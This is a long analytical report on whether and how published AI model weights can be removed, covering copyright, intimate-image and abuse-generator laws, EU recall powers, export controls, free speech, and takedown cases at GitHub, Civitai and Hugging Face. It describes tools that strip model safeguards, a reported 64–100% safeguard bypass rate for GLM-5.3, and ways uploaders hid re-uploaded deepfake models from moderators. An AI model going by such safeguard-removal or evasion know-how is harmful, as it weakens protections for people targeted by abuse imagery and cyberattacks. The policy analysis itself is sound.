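None of this is settled. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and Hogan Lovells' case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the appeal as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The Suno judgment is not final either, but GEMA can enforce the order on stored parameters in the meantime if it provides €150,000 as security. The EU's Court of Justice may also have to decide whether memorisation is copying. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to that court thinks Google could be liable when its Gemini model's responses infringe copyright. That opinion concerns output, so a court could accept it without treating the weights as a copy.

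Getty also won permission to appeal, as Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports, and took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The outcome matters for downloads because, as Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) points out, a different decision could have made every UK download of a model trained on unlicensed work an infringement. Rights holders would then need to show only that their work was in the training data, not that the model repeats it.

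US law is also unsettled. The Copyright Office said in a May 2025 report that weights may be copies of works the model has memorised. In 2023, however, a federal judge called it "nonsensical" to claim that Meta's LLaMA models were an adaptation of the books they were trained on. An author could send a section 512 notice about an open-weight model based on the Copyright Office's view, but might lose if the uploader contested the notice.

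### Laws against harmful images and the tools that make them

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 covers intimate images, including AI-generated ones, published without the consent of the person shown. The National Law Review (2026) reports that platforms have had to run a removal process for such images since 19 May 2026. When the person shown or a representative sends a request, the platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The victim cannot sue a platform that fails to act. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can enforce the duty, according to Wilson Sonsini's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Up to President Trump's Desk* (2025).

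The removal duty almost certainly covers only images, not model weights. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Notice and removal of nonconsensual intimate visual depictions*, a request must concern an "intimate visual depiction" already on the platform. One argument for a wider reading is that the Act borrows its definition from older statutes, under which a visual depiction includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". Congress wrote those words with ordinary image files in mind, but a lawyer could try to apply them to a model fine-tuned to produce nude pictures of one real woman.

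The argument is weak because an image file converts into one particular picture, while weights produce a different picture for each prompt and may never produce an intimate one. The woman could have sample images removed from the model's page on a site like Civitai, but the model itself could stay up.

The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a child sexual abuse image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition covers programs and electronic information made or adapted to create such images, so it can include a file of model weights. Prosecutors would have to show this purpose, so the offence would cover an image model fine-tuned on abuse images, but normally not a general model that can produce them if misused.

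Unlike the other grounds, this offence covers possession. A copyright notice has no effect on copies people have already downloaded, but this offence gives those people a strong reason to delete their copies and gives the police a reason to search for them. It is the closest thing to a legal basis for erasing a model, at least within the UK. The police still have to find the copies, and a host with no staff or servers in the country can ignore the police.

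The EU's Digital Services Act has the most general procedure. Under Article 16, anyone can notify a host of material they consider illegal, even without a personal stake in it. The notice must give the file's exact location and explain why it is illegal. If a careful host could see that the file is illegal without a detailed legal examination, the host is treated as knowing about it and can become liable unless it acts quickly. The uploader has a right to a statement of reasons for a removal, and larger platforms must also offer a way to complain. These rules apply to any host that serves users in the EU, wherever it is based.

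The sender of a notice has to point to another EU or national law that the file breaks, because the Act itself does not decide what is illegal. This should be easy for a model openly advertised for making child abuse images, in a country that bans such tools. It would be much harder for GEMA to show a host that Kimi K3 contains a song. The host would need evidence of memorisation and a view on a legal theory still under appeal, so it could reasonably argue that the notice had not given it knowledge that the file was illegal.

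In the Suno case, the court refused to treat Suno as a protected host because its own model generated the songs. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim to that protection for weights that someone else uploaded. An inference provider that selects a model and sells its output looks more like Suno.

### Recall under the EU AI Act and deletion orders

Article 93 of the EU AI Act explicitly lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also ask the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises serious concerns that the model threatens public safety or other major interests across the EU. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

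A provider that publishes its model's weights is still subject to this power. Cooley explains that the Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but their providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

For finished AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system off the market, and recall as getting it back from users or disabling it. Alibaba could withdraw Qwen3.8-27B in this sense, but could not recall it from people who have downloaded it.

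The Commission also has little power over republishers. Its July 2025 guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Converting a model to GGUF takes almost no computing power. The Commission could therefore fine DeepSeek for failing to withdraw a model while ISTA-DASLab's more popular conversion of it stayed online. The Commission would need the host's cooperation or another legal ground to remove that copy.

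Other regulators have ordered companies to delete models because of how the companies obtained the training data. In 2021 the FTC required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had built from users' photographs without proper consent. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board advised that data protection authorities could order the deletion of a model trained unlawfully on personal data if milder measures were not enough. Such orders work best when the company has kept its model private, because they bind the company that trained the model but not people who have downloaded public weights.

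### US export controls and published weights

The export order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 worked because Anthropic had kept the weights private. US export rules generally don't cover software and technical information that someone has made public without restricting further distribution. Posting a file on an open website is a standard way to do this.

The government followed this approach in its first controls on weights. The category it created in January 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only if their weights were unpublished. The Commerce Department never enforced the category and deleted it in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. The department can therefore use export law to stop a company from sending private weights abroad, but has almost no basis in that law for demanding the removal of public weights. A restrictive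 licence might create some doubt over whether a model counts as published, because the test concerns limits on further distribution.

The department could try to change the rules. It already keeps computer files that let a machine produce key parts of a gun under export control even after someone posts them online, so posting them can require a licence. A similar rule for dangerous weights would let the government act against US uploaders and hosts, but it would not bind Moonshot AI when it publishes a new Kimi model from Beijing.

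Rules aimed at foreign models would need a different statute. The supply-chain powers that the Trump administration considered using against Chinese models rest largely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Congress excluded "information or informational materials" from that law, and in 2020 two federal judges relied on the exclusion when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Nobody has tested whether weights count as informational material, but an importer could seriously argue that they do, since a model file is data that people download and study.

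### The free-speech objection

A government that orders the removal of weights is restricting what people may publish. In the United States, opponents could challenge the order under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech. Their best precedent is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Researchers publish weights for a similar reason, so that others can examine, criticise and improve them. US courts rarely allow the government to ban speech before it happens, so they would be especially suspicious of an order that blocked weights before their release.

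Defenders of removal can answer that weights perform functions as well as communicate. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that broke DVD copy protection, because the order targeted what the program did, regardless of any ideas it expressed. Weights may deserve less protection than source code, since no person writes them and nobody can read an argument in them. But this does not follow automatically from their weak copyright status. Henderson and Lemley leave the constitutional question open and note that speech protection may require a different degree of human control than copyright does.

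If courts followed *Corley*, the government would have to show that removal served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court has shown the government some deference on national security, and in January 2025 it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. A narrow order against a model built to produce child abuse images would probably survive. A ban on every model above a certain size would be much harder to defend, because it would stop much lawful research and business. The government would also have to show that the ban reduced the harm, and copies on foreign sites would make that harder to show.

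The First Amendment does not stop Hugging Face from deleting a model on its own initiative, so officials sometimes prefer to ask a company quietly to remove one. But they may not threaten the company. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that the government cannot coerce a private business into suppressing someone else's speech.

Notice systems carry a related risk, since a host that fears a penalty will tend to delete material before checking the claim. American Action Forum's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* criticised the bill before it passed for its broad scope and weak safeguards against false claims. The Act gives platforms 48 hours to respond and protects them if they remove lawful material in good faith, but it contains no counter-notice procedure. If Congress extended it to models, a single false claim could lead a host to remove a file that thousands of people use lawfully. A longer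 deadline and a right of reply would reduce this risk, but victims would wait longer for help.

European law also protects expression, but governments there can restrict it more easily if the restriction is proportionate to its aim. This gives them more room to order a dangerous model's removal, but a court would still ask whether a milder measure would work.

| Legal ground | Who can use it | Target | Main weakness |
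|---|---|---|---|
| US section 512 notice for copyright in the weights | The model's maker | Hosts | The weights probably have no copyright |
| Licence terms | The model's maker | People who accepted the licence and broke it | Permissive licences allow lasting use, and later recipients may never have agreed to the terms |
| Copyright in training data | Authors, musicians, photographers and their representatives | Makers, hosts and inference providers | Courts disagree on whether weights contain copies, and appeals are under way |
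| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | The person shown in an intimate image | Platforms that publish users' material | It covers images, and almost certainly not models |
| UK offence on abuse image generators | Police and prosecutors | Anyone who makes, keeps or supplies one | It excludes general-purpose models |
| EU Digital Services Act notice | Anyone | Hosts with users in the EU | Another law must make the file illegal |
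| EU AI Act withdrawal or recall | European Commission | The model's provider | The provider cannot recall other people's copies |
| Deletion orders over misused data | The FTC and European data protection authorities | The company that trained the model | They do not bind people who downloaded the weights |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Exporters of private weights | Published weights generally fall outside the rules |

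## What happened when models were taken down

Courts have barely begun to apply these laws to published weights, so hosts have mostly decided for themselves what to remove. The first widely reported takedown involved LLaMA, a family of text models from Meta.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. They had to apply for access and accept a licence that forbade commercial use. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Others soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests.

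Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice through OpSec, a brand-protection company. The notice, which GitHub published, is dated 20 March, about two and a half weeks after the leak. OpSec named a single repository, llama-dl, and alleged that GitHub was "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading and/or streaming" of Meta's model.

That wording covers both the weights and a tool for fetching them, but the repository almost certainly held a tool. LLaMA's four versions total 118 billion parameters, or 236 GB at 16 bits each, and GitHub blocks ordinary files larger than 100 MB. "dl" is also a common abbreviation for "download". GitHub therefore removed a convenient way to get the weights, while the weights stayed on other computers.

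Hundreds of users had forked llama-dl, making linked copies of the repository under their own accounts. OpSec's employee claimed to have reviewed a "representative number" of the forks and said that they believed all or most infringed in the same way. Because of that statement, and because the network had more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403. GitHub published the notice on 21 March, one day after it was dated. OpSec did not have to list the forks, so users who had added other material to theirs would have lost access to that too.

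GitHub had good reason to act quickly, since its *DMCA Takedown Policy* says that keeping the safe harbour is important to the company. It is unclear whether anyone filed a counter-notice. In a draft counter-notice dated 31 March and posted online, someone argued that copyright did not protect LLaMA because the model was a functional product of mathematics, but the spaces for the sender's name and contact details were blank.

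The notice came too late to contain the model. Within weeks of the leak, Simon Willison had the 13-billion-parameter version running on a MacBook Pro, and another user ran the largest version on a single A100 accelerator. A 4chan user, Alfredo Ortega, built a chatbot that other people prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded the weights legitimately, so even removing every leaked copy might not have prevented this.

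Researchers at Stanford University were more cautious. After fine-tuning LLaMA to follow instructions, they withheld the resulting weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. This fits the prediction in *Runaway LLaMA* that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors used the leaked files. One research group is thin evidence, but a university has more reason to comply than an anonymous 4chan user because it has a reputation to protect and a legal department.

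### How open releases changed Meta's position

In March 2023, almost anyone who offered LLaMA for download lacked Meta's permission, so Meta only had to identify the file. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 to the public under its own licence, and from then on it normally had to show that the person sharing a copy had broken the licence. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, notes that the Llama 3 licence does not specify whether someone in breach gets time to fix the problem before having to delete the files.

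In May 2026, a company acting for Meta emailed a legal notice to Heretic, a free software project whose tool removes the safeguards from models. The project then deleted its Llama derivatives from every repository it controlled, according to AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. Neither this account nor Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* identifies the legal ground. The most likely ground is a breach of the licence, since Meta had published the original models for anyone who accepted its terms.

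The deletion covered only the project's own uploads. The tool stayed available, and so did any Llama derivatives that other people had made with it. In response to Meta's letter, the project also copied its code to Codeberg, a host based in Germany, and began working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one company.

The files were probably not a great loss to anyone, since someone who wanted a capable model without safeguards in 2026 had many better ones to choose from. In its reply, the project joked that 168 models from 23 competitors ranked above Llama on the LM Arena leaderboard.

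Meta has since given up most of its power to recall its newer open models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta announced a new focus on open-weight models in August 2026 and released one called Muse Glimmer. Willison welcomed the model's "clean Apache 2.0 license", which OpenAI also chose for gpt-oss-120b. Under that license, Meta would have no obvious basis for sending a similar letter about a derivative that follows the terms.

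### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai, a hosting platform for image models, removed far more files in 2025 because of payment companies. Many of the files on the site are LoRAs, small add-ons that make an image model reliably draw a particular person, object or style. Users had made LoRAs of thousands of real people, mostly women, and used them to create sexual images without consent. The companies that process card payments did not want to be associated with this material. In May 2025, Civitai announced that it would ban all models of real people.

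The site then deleted at least 50,000 models, according to Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, whose findings 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Moderators could easily apply the ban consistently because they only had to establish that a model depicted a real person, not guess how people would use it. The ban also removed models with legitimate uses, including two of Vladimir Putin that someone might have wanted for satire.

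Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models. Some users had begun saving copies earlier that month, when the company first indicated that its rules would change, and the announcement sped up their work. They organised on the chat service Discord and shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. By mid-July they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 models. A warning is fair to people who want to keep their own lawful work, but this one also helped people who wanted to get round the ban.

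The archivists disguised the copies on Hugging Face with names like "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website listed the original names, showed sample images and linked to the files. Targeting either site could have made the models harder to find. If the separate website had closed, the files would have remained on Hugging Face, but most people would have had no practical way to tell what each one was.

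404 Media found copies of roughly one in ten of the deleted models. This is a minimum, because the reporter relied on the archivists' index, which they were still adding to. The index also would not include copies on other sites or private computers.

### What Hugging Face did with the re-uploads

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent", but in July 2025 it did not explicitly forbid models of real people. This policy is harder to enforce than Civitai's ban because the same LoRA can produce an ordinary portrait or a pornographic image. But the names and descriptions of many re-uploaded files showed that their makers had designed them for pornographic image generators, so those files did not present this difficulty.

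The AI news site Transformer found in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* that the models were still online more than a week after the first report. One was explicitly for making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, and had been on the site for almost five months. Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models it had reviewed. By 24 July the company had removed some of them but had not banned the most prolific uploaders. Hugging Face's head of communications asked people who found such content to report it on the site or by email.

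Without waiting for reports, Hugging Face could have found many of the files by comparing their hashes with those of the models Civitai had deleted. Wagner and Cetinic had a spreadsheet with the hash of every deleted model, which 404 Media used to trace the copies. This check would have found every exact copy, even if it had been renamed. An uploader can defeat it by changing the file slightly, but the archivists had some reason not to, because they used the original hashes to identify the models in their index.

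By the following summer, the company had removed more content. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, from June 2026, reported that most of the accounts identified a year earlier still existed but had lost some or all of their content. The model of the teenage-looking actress was gone. But another user was hosting more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of political figures, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge, with file names that again made the purpose clear. Hugging Face seems to have acted mainly on the files that journalists listed, leaving similar files up until somebody listed those too.

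The criticism then spread from stored files to Spaces, small applications that let people use a model in their browser. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found evidence of moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited. The organisation also set up its own Spaces, without advertising them as sexual tools, to see what people would ask for. Of the requests it received, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or about six in ten of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. These requests came only from the organisation's own Spaces, so the share could be quite different elsewhere.

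Politicians responded within days. In a letter for the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face how many Spaces and other tools it had removed, and gave it until 20 August to answer. The letter describes a test in which seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces undressed a clothed woman in an image when given a six-word prompt. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content.

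Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers, but argued that it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. This is believable, because a single filter would have to work with Spaces that users write in many different ways. But Hugging Face could instead have tested the most popular image-editing Spaces, as AI Forensics did, and switched off those that failed. People could still have downloaded the weights, but those without suitable hardware or technical skill would have lost an easy way to use them.

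### Hate speech, voices and cyberattacks

Hugging Face had no content policy when it faced its first major dispute over a model. In summer 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open-weight text model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He used the model, GPT-4chan, to post over 30,000 messages on the same board, and uploaded it to Hugging Face for anyone to download.

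According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment three days after the upload. He offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let people try it in a browser or deploy it with one click. This would have kept the file available to researchers while making it less convenient for everyone else. After further discussion, the staff blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool" and that the company should not police what people did with it.

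Hugging Face later wrote a policy, but its decisions remained hard to predict. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had taken down several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice. A co-founder removed one of them, saying that the terms of the underlying software ruled out political uses and that Hugging Face's own terms prohibited impersonation without consent. Models of President Biden's voice stayed online, although the impersonation rule applied equally to them.

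The removals became public weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China had blocked its site, so 404 Media asked whether the company was enforcing its rules selectively. The timing is suspicious but does not show that the Chinese government asked for the removals. Someone may have complained about the Xi models while nobody complained about the Biden ones. A company that relies on complaints will be inconsistent in this way even without a political motive.

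In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader openly marketed for "offensive cyber". The company's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had just reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

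The uploader kept their account and several similar models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that one of these was another version of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards. Its name was almost the same as the deleted model's but left out the words about offensive cyber, and users had to accept conditions before downloading it. This suggests that the name mattered more to Hugging Face than what the model could do, though the name doesn't fully explain the decision, because other users' models stayed up even though they were openly advertised for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated these models differently.

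A rule about a model's purpose is easy to evade if the host judges that purpose by the label. The host could instead remove every model whose safeguards someone has removed. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models tagged this way in July. Such a ban would be more consistent, but it would affect people with good reasons to use these models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, argues that removing the safeguards merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Security researchers, for example, may need answers that the original model would refuse to give.

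Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees distributing models with the safeguards already removed to everyone as different. The difference matters for less skilled attackers, who gain most from a ready-made file. The gain is probably smaller for GLM-5.3, because the original model's safeguards are so easy to bypass.

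Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than ordinary posts because a model can contain objectionable material and also serve as a tool with many uses. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it, but judging a model requires running it with many prompts, and a harmless result doesn't prove that the next one will be harmless. Hugging Face hosts around three million models and can't test each one this way, so it has to rely heavily on names, descriptions and complaints.

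### Legal notices, platform rules and payment pressure

| Case | Source of the pressure | Speed | What disappeared | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Public criticism, with no written rule | More than three days after upload | The model's page and files on Hugging Face | Any copies people had already downloaded |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Copyright notice from Meta | About a day after the notice | 403 GitHub repositories, probably with a download tool | The leaked weights on BitTorrent and private computers |
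| Voice models of Xi Jinping | Hugging Face's rules and a software licence | Not known | Several models | Equivalent models of Joe Biden |
| Civitai, 2025 | Payment companies | Within about two months of the announcement | At least 50,000 models | More than 5,000 copies on Hugging Face |
| Re-uploads on Hugging Face, 2025 | Journalists citing the site's own rules | Days for some files, months for others | Part of the reported material | Other files and most of the accounts |
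| Llama derivatives, 2026 | Legal notice from Meta | Soon after the notice | The Heretic project's own uploads | The tool and other people's derivatives |
| GLM-5.3 variant, 2026 | Not known, but apparently the site's rules | Not known | One model | Similar models, some from the same uploader |

Payment pressure led to the most removals by a wide margin. Civitai deleted over 120 models for every repository GitHub removed after Meta's notice. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the GitHub repositories were mostly copies of one another, while each LoRA Civitai deleted was a separate model. But the difference is too large for this to explain all of it.

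A host can end a copyright owner's threat of damages by deleting the particular files at issue, but a payment company can threaten the site's whole income. Civitai could not count on satisfying its payment processors by deleting individual models after complaints, so it banned the entire category. This also made its decisions more consistent than Hugging Face's.

This consistency was limited to Civitai. The same files moved to Hugging Face, which did not adopt the ban. Hugging Face also has paying customers, and Delangue announced in June 2026 that its annualized revenue had reached $100 million. Payment companies could in principle make similar demands of it, but they have less reason to because pornography is a small part of what the site is known for.

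Pressure from payment companies is also the hardest to challenge. To get llama-dl taken down from GitHub, OpSec had to declare under penalty of perjury that it could act for Meta. GitHub published the letter, and llama-dl's owner had a right to reply. Someone whose lawful model disappeared from Civitai had no comparable procedure for contesting those companies' demands. A payment company could use the same power against any model that embarrassed it, including one that a court would protect.

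Platform rules were the least consistent, but they covered harms that the law did not yet cover. When Transformer first reported on the deepfake models in July 2025, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had explicitly banned distributing tools for making such images. By June 2026 the UK had passed a ban but not yet brought it into force. A woman who found a LoRA of herself on Hugging Face therefore had little to rely on except the site's policy, and the outcome depended on whether the company chose to act on her complaint.

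Legal notices were quick and precise, but a single notice could also reach many copies, as Meta's notice to GitHub did. GitHub could apply it to 402 forks because its software records which repository each fork came from. The archivists who moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face left no such record, and they chose names that hid where the files came from. To remove such copies, a host has to compare the files themselves.

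## How copies survive removal, and what removal still achieves

A host can compare files to find copies on its own servers, but not on other sites or people's disks. The effect of a removal therefore depends on how many copies already exist, who holds them, and how easily a would-be user can find one.

### How often people republish a model

The fullest count of republished copies covers models whose safeguards someone has removed, which are easier to count than most because their uploaders usually advertise the change. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026) searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and checked every upload from 15 prolific accounts. It found 17,727 candidate repositories and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people had uploaded 3,471 original models of this kind and 8,164 compressed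 republications, most of them quantized or converted to run on home computers. Together they made up about half a percent of the site, which had 2.43 million models at the start of 2026, according to 腾讯科技.

Each original was republished 2.4 times on average, but the copies are very unevenly spread. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals, more than nine each. Without that maker, the average falls to about 1.9. Many obscure originals probably have no copies.

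At least 1,055 accounts made original models, and 61% of them published only one. At least 1,011 accounts republished other people's models, but three of them (mradermacher, Triangle104 and RichardErkhov) produced 52% of the copies. Only 24% of the accounts that made original models also republished other people's.

10a Labs concludes that deleting an original hardly reduces a model's availability, because copies remain in other accounts and formats, and on other sites such as Ollama's registry. But one account, mradermacher, holds 36% of the copies, so Hugging Face could remove that share at once by closing it. Another uploader, RichardErkhov, claims to belong to "Team mradermacher", so a single team may account for 40%.

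Closing whole accounts would also remove many unrelated models. The RichardErkhov account has published more than 26,000 models, and only 364 of them are in the study's count, so by closing it Hugging Face would delete about 70 other models for each one it targeted. Hugging Face could instead delete the 364 individually, but the account's owner could then upload them again.

How quickly a host acts may matter more than which account it targets. Republishers work from the maker's public upload, so they would have nothing to convert if a host removed the original before anyone converted it. A host may have little time to do this for popular models, since mradermacher has automated much of the work and takes requests from users, with about 3,000 request threads so far. 10a Labs did not measure the delay between an original upload and its first copy, which would show how fast a host has to act.

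The counts are approximate because nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand and several repositories may hold the same weights. Keyword searches also miss files with uninformative names, like the ones the Civitai archivists used. More importantly, the researchers could count only what was online when they looked, which excludes models Hugging Face had already deleted. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well removal works, though it is good evidence of how models spread.

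### What changed when Triangle104 disappeared

Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. 10a Labs does not give the reason, so Hugging Face may have closed the account or its owner may have left.

The account held 936 of the copies, or 11%. Without them, the average falls from 2.4 copies per original to 2.1. The remaining copies are almost as concentrated as before, because a community account that converts models for Apple computers moves into third place and the new top three accounts hold 48% of them.

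10a Labs writes that Triangle104's models "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem", but gives no count. This is plausible for popular models. One model commissioned by the company Venice.ai had 73 republications, from Triangle104, mradermacher and others, so losing one account would hardly affect its availability. For an obscure model, Triangle104 may have had the only version that would run on a laptop. Someone with the study's data could settle the question by checking how many of the 936 models still have a compressed copy elsewhere, and whether Triangle104's former users now download those copies.

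### The chance that one copy survives

A simple model shows why erasing a popular model is so difficult. Suppose that n copies exist and that a removal campaign eliminates each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it eliminates all of them is p multiplied by itself n times, so:

chance that at least one copy survives = 1 − pⁿ

| Number of copies | Each removed with 90% probability | 95% | 99% |
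|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 92% | 39% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If a campaign had a 95% chance of removing each of 50 copies, two or three would survive on average, and there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. To bring that chance down to 10%, the campaign would need a 99.8% chance of removing each copy. Qwen3.8-27B has millions of downloads. Many people will have deleted the file or downloaded it twice, but the number of copies is still far larger than any in the table.

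The weakest assumption is that each copy is removed independently. Copies on one platform often disappear together. GitHub, for example, removed 402 forks of a LLaMA repository along with the original. Suppose 50 copies are spread over three platforms, and each platform has a 95% chance of deleting all its copies and a 5% chance of deleting none. The chance that at least one copy survives is then 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, compared with 92% if the 50 removals were independent. Here the number of companies that have to agree to a removal matters more than the number of files.

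Other departures from independence make survival more likely. If 49 copies are certain to be removed but the 50th is on an offline disk that nobody knows about, the average probability of removal is 98%. With that average, the formula gives a 64% chance of survival, but the true chance is 100%. Removal can also increase the number of copies, because people who hear of a coming ban save the files, as Civitai's users did in 2025.

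The formula counts the copy on the offline disk as surviving even if the disk's owner never shares it. This makes the formula a fair test of whether every copy has been erased, but a poor guide to how many people can still get the model.

### How many copies are online at any time

A host that receives new uploads every day needs a different calculation. If it removes each upload after a certain delay, the number online settles at:

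copies online = uploads per day × days before removal

10a Labs found that uploads of models without safeguards to Hugging Face peaked in early 2026 at around 1,000 a month, or 33 a day. If Hugging Face had banned these models and removed each one within a day, about 33 would have been online at any time. A delay of two weeks would have left about 460 online, and a delay of six months nearly 6,000. A host can't control how many files people upload, but removing them faster reduces the number online just as effectively as having fewer uploads.

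Makers created about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated the work, and about 338 a month after that. To keep the same number online, a host would have had to cut its delay in removing them to about a quarter of what it was.

The calculation no longer holds if the host never finds some of the files. If it missed 5% of 33 daily uploads, the missed files would add up to about 600 permanent copies in a year, however quickly it removed the rest. This is likely if the host relies on complaints, because people can't report files they haven't noticed. The count also leaves out copies that people downloaded before the host removed a model.

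### Why very large models probably have fewer mirrors

Copying a small model takes less time than a coffee break, but copying one of the largest can take days. File sizes are in bytes and connection speeds in bits, with eight bits to a byte, so:

seconds to copy = size in GB × 8,000 ÷ speed in megabits per second

The table assumes a home connection that receives 100 megabits per second and sends 20, since many home connections are slower at sending.

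| Model | Size | Time to download | Time to upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4 GB | 5 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Qwen3.8-27B, original files | 56 GB | 75 minutes | 6 hours |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 765 GB | 17 hours | 3.5 days |
| Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 31 hours | 6.5 days |

None of these times would stop a determined person, and someone with a gigabit connection could download K3 in about three hours. But a volunteer who wants to preserve many models can store and share a small one using very little disk space or bandwidth, while K3 would fill most of a 2-terabyte drive.

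The available evidence suggests that volunteers prefer smaller files. 10a Labs found that 41% of the models in its data had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A small number of users downloading very large models raised the average.

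Pirate Face's home page, *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, allows a more direct comparison. The site offers Hugging Face models for peer-to-peer download, and a September 2026 copy of the page lists eight models with both a file size and the number of people sharing them. The four models under 15 GB were each shared by three to nine people. Of the four over 50 GB, Qwen3.8-27B was shared by seven people and the other three, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by one each. Eight models are far too few to separate the effect of size from that of age or popularity, and two of the large ones had been updated only days earlier.

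The largest models are still hard to erase, even though fewer hobbyists have copies. Inference providers keep copies of Kimi K3 because they earn money from it, and Moonshot AI has the originals in China. These holders are much easier to identify than anonymous hobbyists, so a government could contact many of them. But it would need companies in several countries to cooperate, and anyone with a large enough drive could still keep a private copy.

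### Peer-to-peer sharing

BitTorrent, the most common system for peer-to-peer sharing, splits a file into pieces and gives each piece a hash. People who share the whole file are called seeders. A downloader's program collects different pieces from several people at once, checks them against the hashes, and passes them on to other downloaders. LLaMA spread this way in 2023.

A takedown request can shut down the website that lists a torrent, or the tracker, a server that tells users' computers about one another. Seeders, the users who share complete copies of the file, can continue without either, because many torrent programs can find them through other users and anyone can repost the listing on a new site. But if no seeder is online and some pieces of the file are missing from every downloader's partial copy, nobody can complete the download. The listing site llama.garden lets visitors flag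 torrents that have no seeders, which suggests that torrents lack seeders often enough to be a nuisance.

Several projects in 2026 tried to make open-weight models less dependent on Hugging Face. After the US government restricted some closed models in June, users in an NVIDIA forum thread titled *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6* discussed how to prepare for limits on Hugging Face. One person mentioned ModelScope, a Chinese hosting platform, as an alternative. Another kept models on portable hard drives in sealed bags with packets of drying agent, where no host or government could find them by searching the internet.

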